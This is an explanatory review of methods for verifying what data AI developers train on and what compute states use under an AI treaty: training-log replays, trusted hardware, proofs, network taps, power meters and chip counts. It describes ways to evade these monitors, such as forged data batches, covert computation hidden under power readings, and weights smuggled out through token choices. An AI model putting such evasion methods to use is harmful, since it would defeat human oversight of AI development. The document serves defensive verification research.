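Suppose a developer trained on a pirated book and wants to deny it. The true log would pass a replay, but it includes the book. So the developer searches for a batch without the book that changes the weights in almost the same way, and logs that batch instead. If this works, a successful replay doesn't show which data the developer used.

Suppose a model has a single weight, each document pushes that weight up by some amount, and the update is the average push. Two documents that push by 2 and 4 give an update of 3, and so do two that push by 1 and 5, so the second pair can substitute for the first. Such a substitute is easy to find for one weight, but a real model has billions, and the substitute batch must come close to the original update on all of them at once.

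*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) traces the attack to Thudi and colleagues, who proved that near-perfect substitute batches almost certainly exist when batches are large enough and both datasets come from the same distribution. To look for one using their method, the developer sets aside the documents it wants to hide, draws many random batches from the rest and keeps the one whose update is closest to the original batch's.

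Suliman and colleagues tested whether a verifier would notice forged batches. They repeated honest training steps on several kinds of model to measure ordinary rounding differences, then compared these with the errors from forged batches, which were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who first measures the ordinary differences and sets the error limit accordingly would therefore reject existing forgeries, but one who guesses a generous limit might accept them.

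Baluta and colleagues argued that the verifier should require an exact match, and proved that existing attacks can't produce one. Suliman and colleagues reply that this works only if the verifier has the original hardware and software, which often won't be possible.

A cleverer attack might still find an exact match. Suliman and colleagues studied a simple type of network for which finding a substitute batch means solving a system of linear equations. There may be infinitely many solutions, but most aren't usable data, since an image can't have a pixel value of −40 or 900, for example. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid solution is infeasible even for very simple models, but they haven't proved it.

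Choi and colleagues' reply is the most useful because it doesn't depend on how large a difference the verifier tolerates. They would require the developer to commit to the order of its data before training, so it can't swap a batch once it knows what update the replacement has to imitate. The verifier then needs evidence that the commitment came first, such as an entry in a public log.

### Training Witnesses

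Saving frequent checkpoints of a large model is slow and takes a lot of storage. In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma replace most checkpoints with short summaries. An attesting program runs beside the training software and keeps a log, which they call a tape.

1. Before training starts, the program records hashes of the starting weights and of the code that performs each update.
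2. Before each update, it records a summary of the weights, a hash of the batch and a hash of the optimizer state, the running averages that help decide how far to move each weight.
3. After the update, it summarises the new weights and optimizer state.
4. It uses these entries and a secret to decide at random whether to replay the update. The trainer can't predict the choice, so it can't save its cheating for updates that will escape a replay.
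5. In a replay, the program runs the declared code on the declared batch. It then compares the weight summary, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with what the trainer produced.
6. It signs the entry, which includes a hash of the previous one, and discards the signing key.

The verifier later checks that each update starts where the last one ended and that the finished model matches the tape.

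The weight summary, or sketch, comes from multiplying each matrix of weights by a fixed, much smaller matrix. A simplified version shows why this helps. Take four weights a, b, c and d, and record only two numbers:

a + b + c + d and a + 2b + 3c + 4d

Changing one weight changes the first number. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the first number unchanged but changes the second. To keep both the same, a cheat must alter at least three weights, such as by adding 1 to a, subtracting 2 from b and adding 1 to c. The real sketch has many more numbers, so a change that leaves them all the same must affect many weights.

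Training on undeclared data also changes the optimizer state, so replaying that update would expose it. Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of updates. At that rate, the chance of detection reaches 95% only after the trainer has falsified 299 updates. In their tests, the system almost always detected data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. It detected both added and omitted text, whereas the 2023 memorisation test did poorly on additions.

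Those tests spread the tampering evenly through training. If 250 poisoned documents fall in 250 separate updates, each with a 1% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If the trainer puts them all in one update, the chance is 1%, although the poison may also have less effect that way.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker if the trainer edits the weights directly in a way the sketch can't detect, because a replay would catch the edit only if it picked one of the altered weights. With 1,000 altered weights out of two billion, the chance is 0.01 × 1,000 / (2 × 10^9), or 1 in 200 million. Liu and Sharma tried to find harmful edits of this kind in a model with 100 million parameters. The sketch detected the edits they reported, and the closer an edit came to preserving the sketch, the less it could change the model's behaviour on chosen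 text without damaging its behaviour elsewhere.

The system was tested on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, a 65-day run would take about 77 days. The figures come from training split between two GPUs, where the system can do some of its work while the chips exchange data. Nobody has yet shown how much time and memory it would add on thousands of chips.

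The tape also lets a publisher look for its own text. The program hashes every run of tokens of a fixed length, so the publisher can hash passages from a book and search for matches. If the developer removed a comma from chapter one, passages elsewhere would still match, but the search would miss a paraphrase.

A verifier who relies on the training log makes two large assumptions, the first of which is about the starting weights. Liu and Sharma wanted the method to work for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model, so they don't require the starting weights to be random. They assume that the verifier, who receives these weights, would notice any large amount of undeclared information in them. That seems optimistic, because nobody can tell what billions of weights contain by reading them. A developer could train on pirated books for a month, then start the log and accurately record a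 month of training on licensed text.

The other concerns the attesting program, which runs on the trainer's own machine and uses obfuscated code to protect its secrets. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't extract the code, imitate it or alter it without breaking the tape. Yet they assume that the trainer controls the machine's memory and storage, and they describe one of the safeguards against tampering as "best-effort". Obfuscation may be enough for a research leaderboard like the one they have built, but a company hiding illegal data could spend months reverse-engineering the program. They also describe a version that replaces the obfuscation with cryptographic proofs that the attesting program ran correctly, but their practical system omits these proofs to save time.

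### PAL\*M

Another way to protect the attesting program is to run it in a trusted execution environment. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) does this with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. The training job runs inside the protected area, where software hashes the dataset, settings, tokenizer and finished model. The processor signs the hashes together with a measurement of the software. The verifier learns, without replaying the training, that known software turned data with one hash into a model with another.

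Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the machine's owner controls. The owner could present one version of the data for hashing and another for training. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record as the software reads it for use. But training reads records in random order, which would change the result of an ordinary chain of hashes each time. PAL\*M instead turns each record and its position number into a large number, and multiplies these numbers together modulo a prime. The product is the same in any order. The position numbers stop the owner from supplying record 7 when the software requests record 3.

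The table gives times for several tasks. Where a task used a dataset, the data stayed on disk.

| Task | Without PAL\*M's measurements | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Running the MMLU benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| A chat session with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
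| Answering one question with Llama 3.1 8B | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Calculating statistics about a large dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations. They understate it by dividing the extra time by the longer total instead of the original time; the chat session took 13% longer. Both timings include the slowdown from running in a trusted execution environment, so the difference between them excludes that slowdown. Even so, the added time is modest for long jobs such as training. It is large for quick ones because hashing an 8-billion-parameter model takes almost half a minute, however short the question.

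PAL\*M's benchmark attestation would prevent a developer from inventing a score, which a signature on the score alone can't do. The signed evidence ties the score to a particular model and set of questions. If the developer also had an attestation for the training data, a customer could check whether that data included the questions.

These results depend on the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated tool to verify that their protocol is secure, assuming that Intel's and NVIDIA's chips work as described. Like Intel, they exclude physical attacks, which matter most when the developer owns the machines. They also exclude side channels, through which a chip can leak secrets. Their system covers only one GPU, and they leave training across many machines to future work.

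A verifier who receives the dataset's hash must also know what it refers to. In PAL\*M, the verifier relies for this on a trusted authority that publishes reference values, such as the hash of a dataset it considers acceptable. The chip provides no way to check whether the authority was right.

### Proofs that assume an authentic dataset

Zero-knowledge proofs of training could remove the need to trust the chip or show anyone the data, but they are extremely slow. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) estimate that proving every step of training for VGG-11, an image-recognition model, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

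Akgül and colleagues save time by proving only fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. In their basic set-up, each step took about 17 seconds to prove, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. Checking the final proof took under 0.2 seconds.

Tan and colleagues prove a narrower property, directional sharpness. To measure it, they nudge the finished weights several times and record how much the model's errors on its training data increase. The errors tend to increase more in models that have memorised their examples or contain a hidden backdoor than in models that will do well on new data. The measure flagged the memorising and backdoored models even when their test scores looked fine. Proving the measurement for VGG-11 took 89 minutes.

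The proof refers to a dataset, D, that the developer has committed to. Tan and colleagues write, "We assume that D is authenticated," and place attacks in which the developer forges the dataset "outside our threat model". They add that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. The dataset's authenticity is therefore an unverified claim, introduced before any of the cryptography begins. A developer that commits to a doctored dataset could get a valid proof about it.

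Assuming that the dataset is authentic is reasonable for measuring a model's quality, especially when a developer is checking its own work. The assumption is much less helpful to a regulator who wants to know what the developer trained on, because it presupposes the answer. Tan and colleagues suggest that outside authentication, trusted sources or additional proofs could establish the dataset's authenticity. Each requires tracing the data back to where the developer got it.

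### Licences, consent, authorship and synthetic text

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026) describes a company that wants to train a diagnostic model on medical records. A patient could download her record from the hospital's website and send it in, but she could also edit it first. To let the company tell an edited record from the hospital's version, the survey suggests using an oracle, a program that can prove a file came from a particular website without requiring changes to the site.

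An oracle proves where data came from, but Allen and colleagues stress that it can't ensure the data is correct. If a doctor typed the wrong diagnosis, the oracle would deliver the mistake. A hospital has good reasons to keep accurate records, so data from one is strong evidence. Data from a social media site is much weaker evidence, because anybody can post there.

Licences have a similar weakness. Suppose a stranger copies a novelist's story to another site and selects "CC BY 4.0", a licence that permits reuse with credit. A developer's crawler downloads the page and records the licence correctly. The developer hashes the record, trains on the story in a trusted execution environment and proves every step. The stranger had no right to license the story, but no later check would reveal that. Akgül and colleagues cite earlier research that found licensing and attribution problems in widely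 used datasets.

A Merkle commitment makes licences easier to audit, because the developer can't remove problematic documents once an auditor has drawn a sample. But rereading a document's licence field wouldn't show whether it is correct. To check that, the auditor would have to trace each sampled document to its real author, who may be anonymous or dead.

It may be more practical to let authors search for their own work, as domain owners do with website certificates. The passage hashes in Training Witnesses could support this if developers published them. An author who found a match could say whether the licence was genuine. The developer would still have to include all its training data in the log, and authors would have to search the log.

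Consent is harder to trace because one file can involve several people. In the medical example, the patient starts the transfer from her own account, which is some evidence that she agreed to it. Allen and colleagues also list email among the private data that developers might want. If she shared her inbox, the oracle could prove the messages were authentic but would provide no evidence that the people who wrote to her had agreed to share them.

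Developers also train on synthetic text, which is written by other models. Allen and colleagues cite an estimate that it could make up 80% of training data by 2028. Suppose a developer has a model write a million summaries of novels, then trains a second model on them. The second model's log can accurately list the summaries as documents the developer generated itself. To find out whether the summaries draw on pirated novels, a regulator would also need the first model's training log, and the logs of any models that wrote text used to train it.

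That works only for synthetic text that the developer declares. Crawlers also collect pages that people wrote with a chatbot and published under their own names. The developer may sincerely label these pages as human writing, and a page's hash does not depend on who wrote it.

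## Monitoring data centres between rival states

A training log covers only the runs a developer chooses to log. If two rival governments agreed to limit AI training, each would worry most about the runs the other left out. The prover would be a state acting with its companies. It would own every chip and could spend years preparing to cheat. It would also expect the verifier, a rival state, to steal its models given the chance.

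Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear material and broke the verifier's job into these questions:

- Are the declared workloads correct and compliant? A state might lie about which data it trained a model on, or truthfully declare a model that the treaty forbids.
- Are there undeclared workloads on known chips?
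- Are there chips that the verifier doesn't know about?

A state that wants to cheat will pick whichever route is least likely to expose it. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a secret data centre only 30% of the time, the state will build the data centre, so better checks on declarations won't help. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for months, because checking smaller jobs would require intrusive checks on many more computers.

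### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to check declared workloads without showing them to the rival state. The method relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the taps in more detail.

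Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract.

1. The request reaches a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips, through a monitored cable. The answer goes back the same way, and a tap copies everything that passes.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It can't tell which bytes belong to the contract and which belong to other customers.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier along an optical fibre, and a splitter sends the prover an identical copy. Each side records when they arrive. The tap doesn't report the time itself, because a dishonest tap could hide messages in the last digits.
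4. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to check that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which states what each group of hashes contains.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random. It sends this challenge through a one-way link to an auditing room inside the prover's data centre, which may hold as few as three racks of computers.
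6. The prover gives the auditing room the original traffic for those hashes, along with the model and settings it says it used.
7. The room contains at least three separate sets of computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the request through the declared model again and compares the answers. It also checks whether the treaty allows the model and this use of it.
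8. If all the sets reach the same verdict, the room releases it to both sides. A clean result might consist only of the hashes that passed.

The verifier never sees the contract or the model. The prover can't invent a history afterwards because it committed to the traffic before it knew which hashes the verifier would choose.

If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. But if re-execution gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the sets of computers disagree, the room releases nothing and the two sides investigate. Even a disagreement can leak information, because the verifier could program its computers to signal a single bit by giving a wrong verdict. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults.

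Cankaya also warns that a stray cosmic ray can cause a mismatch. A treaty would soon collapse if it treated every mismatch as cheating, but excusing them all would make it easy for cheats to blame random errors. The draft calls for an agreed procedure to distinguish such errors from cheating but leaves its details open.

### What the splitters prove

An optical splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, so that light from one also enters the other. It contains no chip or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The prover also receives whatever the verifier's tap sends, and neither side can interfere with the other's copy. Cankaya and colleagues say this "places the root of trust in physics".

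A dishonest tap could still send secrets by varying the timing or brightness of the light. A gateway that the prover controls prevents this by converting the light into an electrical signal and back, then sending the hashes on its own schedule. The gateway could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns its output to the verifier's device for comparison.

Some numbers in the header of each network packet must be unpredictable for security, and a prover could use them to smuggle out data. The design replaces them with numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a string of bits, then both reveal their strings and combine them. If the prover's bits are 1011 and the verifier's are 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its bits at random.

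The physics of an optical splitter guarantees only that both sides receive the same light. Each side still needs a computer it trusts to work out what the hashes should be. Cankaya says each side should distrust any chip that it didn't make and assemble at home, a standard that the United States and China might meet for simple devices but most countries could not. A splitter also can't show whether it is on the right cable, and a tap on the wrong one would produce accurate hashes of irrelevant traffic.

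Running a large model again requires powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes letting a small trusted computer manage an untrusted AI chip. The computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so a corrupted chip can't just repeat it. However, the prover supplies those inputs and might try to hide a hint about the answer in them.

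### How many records the verifier has to check

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 0.96

Repeated cheating is even more likely to be caught. A state that misreported 0.1% of its records every month, and faced 3,200 challenges each time, would have about a 1 in 600 chance of escaping detection for two months in a row.

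But if one forbidden request is hidden among ten million records, 3,200 challenges have about a 0.03% chance of finding it. The method is therefore better for enforcing limits on large-scale training or use than for enforcing a ban on a single dangerous query.

The formula also holds only if re-execution exposes every false record in the sample, which requires the original computation to be exactly repeatable. Cankaya argues that the prover can avoid the rounding differences that complicate replays of training if it records the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Other hardware can then reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

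If the verifier accepts near matches instead, the prover can hide data in the chatbot's answers. A model often has several plausible next words, and the choice among them can carry a coded message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a check with some tolerance still lets through about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

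At that rate, the prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU runs at full speed and the prover controls all the answers.

### What the taps take as given

The taps monitor the cables around a pod, so they are useful only if no traffic bypasses them. Cankaya assumes that the system is already correctly installed and defers the question of how to install it securely. This omission matters between rivals, because a device swapped on the first day could undermine every later check.

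| What the design takes as given | What happens if it is false | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Guards control who enters the building and what they touch | The prover can replace or alter a tap | Continuous monitoring, with random inspections of the equipment |
| All the cabling is correct | Results leave along a cable with no tap | Continuous monitoring of the cables |
| There are no hidden links by radio, sound or power line | Results leave without using the monitored cables | Sensors, filters, shielding and jamming |
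| The verifier has a full count of chips | The prover does the forbidden work somewhere else | None; the design covers only known data centres |

Cankaya doesn't expect to eliminate hidden links, but thinks keeping them below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same link could carry roughly 20 words of text per second, so someone could run a secret model inside the data centre and send out its answers.

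Training is harder to monitor than chatbot requests. A pod of a few hundred chips can answer requests by itself, but a large training run may use a whole data centre. The verifier then has to treat the entire cluster as one unit or put taps on the much faster links between its chips. Cankaya isn't sure how practical those taps would be.

### Can a power meter reveal hidden work?

The taps could catch the results of a secret job as they leave the pod, but they don't show what the chips did before then. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, to look for undeclared work. In April 2026, Ansari rated power monitoring as ready for coarse detection but found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms.

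In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to work out how much computation a dishonest operator could hide from a power meter. They assumed, in the verifier's favour, that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. Without the second assumption, a company could declare a huge job, skip it and use the electricity for something else.

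The energy a chip uses per operation varies. On NVIDIA's A100, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on how many bits represented each number. The numbers' values also mattered, since multiplying zeros uses less energy than multiplying other numbers. The same meter reading can therefore come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

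A cheat can exploit this by running the declared job as cheaply as possible and spending the energy it saves on hidden work. The most it can hide is

(D × (r_high − r_low) + S) / r_hidden

where D is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy that each could plausibly use, S is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else, and r_hidden is the energy per hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared job leaves free.

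The worst case comes when the declared job uses 42% of the chip's capacity. Its 16-bit operations could plausibly use 2.19 picojoules each but might use only 1.10, while hidden 8-bit operations use as little as 0.51. As a share of everything the chip could do in 16-bit format over the same period, the hidden work could reach

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The 0.26 comes from the uncertainty in the chip's other energy use. The answer can exceed 1 because the A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the remaining 58% of the time, it could do 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times its 16-bit capacity, so the hidden work would just fit.

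This calculation combines the most favourable conditions for the cheat, which may not all be possible at once, so Kimpson and colleagues also tried the attack on a real chip. They ran an honest job on data that takes a lot of energy to process, then ran the same job on data that takes less and added hidden work until the energy use matched. The hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity. The true limit on hidden work for this chip is therefore between 41% and 116% of capacity, which is too high for a power meter to be much use by itself.

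The meter is more useful when the verifier has more information. Each row of the table below adds to what the verifier knows in the row above. The last column extends the results to Gloria Z's example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations per second. This assumes that the percentages for one A100 would hold for every chip in the data centre.

| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it can't rule out | Time to hide 10^24 operations |
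|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% | 1 day |
| The energy use of the declared work, from running it again, and the chip's clock speed and data movement | 34% | 3 days |
| That any hidden work resembles one of two language-model tasks the researchers measured | 7.1% | 16 days |
| That the chip was already in use, not cold, throughout | 5.9% | 20 days |

Gloria Z's hidden job, which used 1% of the computing power, would take about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict treaty threshold. Even in the last row of the table, the meter could miss almost six times as much hidden work. If the declarations are accurate but leave out 1% of the computing power, a power meter almost certainly won't reveal the omission.

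The later rows are also hard to achieve. Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use way for a verifier to observe the clock speed, and without that information, rerunning the declared work barely improves on the first row. They measured energy with the A100's own counter. An external meter would also pick up cooling and power losses, which would leave more room to hide undeclared work. They haven't extended the result to a whole data centre, where the operator could also choose how to spread work among thousands of chips.

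Cankaya suggests another test for hidden work, in which the verifier fills all of a pod's free memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces and allows very little time to reply. If a secret model occupied some of that memory, the pod would have no room for all the random data and would reply late or not at all. Filling the chips' fast memory would take tens of minutes, and filling the pod's solid-state drives would take hours.

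### Chips that nobody declared

Taps and meters can't monitor a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem outside their design.

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper on verification suggests that inspectors visit data centres to count chips and check them for tampering, which it says could start almost immediately. It recommends tracking chips rather than buildings because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Location checks could help confirm where a listed chip is, but they can't find one that was never listed.

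The count has the same problem as a state's first declaration of nuclear material. Inspectors can confirm that 10,000 listed chips are present without learning that another 100 are in a warehouse. Those 100 chips would do as much secret work as the diverted 1% in Gloria Z's example. They would also be too few for Baker and colleagues' scheme, which is designed to detect thousands. A treaty with a threshold of 10^24 operations would therefore need a more precise count than their scheme offers.

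Satellites and spies could look for larger secret sites. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect the heat from an undeclared data centre. Imaging is most useful for a big, isolated site and least useful for a few racks inside an ordinary office building or factory.

### Should rivals try to build a chip they both trust?

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to developing AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Nuclear engineers have spent three decades looking for an information barrier that both sides would accept, even though such devices are far simpler than an AI chip.

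Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more hopeful in *Part III*, the last of three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. In their proposal, a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure monitors each AI chip. They see several ways for rival governments to come to trust the processor, such as reviewing an existing open-source design, or developing a new one together and making each side justify every choice.

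If neither approach satisfied them, two rival blocs could each make their own guarantee processor and install both in every device. The device would lock whenever the processors gave different answers, so a back door in one wouldn't be enough to cheat. The two blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the answers. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

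This approach is close to Cankaya's, since both rely on devices from rival makers to check each other. But Cankaya's system needs people or sensors to watch every monitored data centre for as long as the treaty lasts. Guarantee processors would need less attention after installation if their enclosures worked, but inspectors would have to watch the factories and shipments closely.

Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart about one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker had sabotaged 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. If the attacker had sabotaged just one, the chance would be 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie say one sabotaged device may be enough to steal a powerful model.

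Guarantee processors could also prevent forbidden work, which taps can't do. A state would then have to worry that a rival might use the same feature to disable the state's chips in a crisis. Cankaya's taps only collect evidence, which may make them easier for governments to accept.

Cankaya's approach has the advantage of speed. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford, July 2025) that devices outside the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused work to develop and install. New security features inside the chips would take years to spread, because only newly made chips would have them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

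Rivals might still be able to trust a chip, and a simple one might be enough. Harack and colleagues suggest that two states could jointly make narrow-purpose verification devices in older factories, since these devices don't need the most advanced circuits. For a similar reason, Kütt and Glaser chose a 1970s processor for warhead inspections. Cankaya's argument is much stronger against a shared AI chip than against a shared device that only calculates hashes.

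### What exists so far

Engineers have built several parts of these systems, but mostly for other purposes or in small experiments.

| Component | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products; Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to monitor traffic on its Frankfurt exchange | A commercial tap that hashes traffic with simple fixed circuits |
| Device that removes hidden messages from packet headers | A prototype from Rice University, built on a programmable network switch | A version with its functions fixed in hardware |
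| Gateway that combines cleaning and hashing | A software simulation at about 39 megabits per second | A physical device; a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second |
| Exact re-execution | An emulator tested on a 4-billion-parameter model | Faster software and tests on the largest models |
| Auditing room with three parties' computers | A design on paper | A working prototype |
| Power monitoring against a cheat | Experiments on individual A100 chips | Tests with external meters on a whole data centre |
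| Tamper-resistant metering on AI chips | Designs, but no working prototype as of April 2026, according to Ansari | A prototype, then years of production |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could use existing means to verify many agreements, such as a promise to pool resources for a shared AI project. They say the same of agreements to share chips or knowledge about AI risks, provided the sender can accept the danger of misuse. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort, including building a neutral data centre where both sides could run sensitive checks.

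A first demonstration could be much smaller. Cankaya and colleagues say it might need only one AI server, one gateway and one verification server, and they expect it to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.
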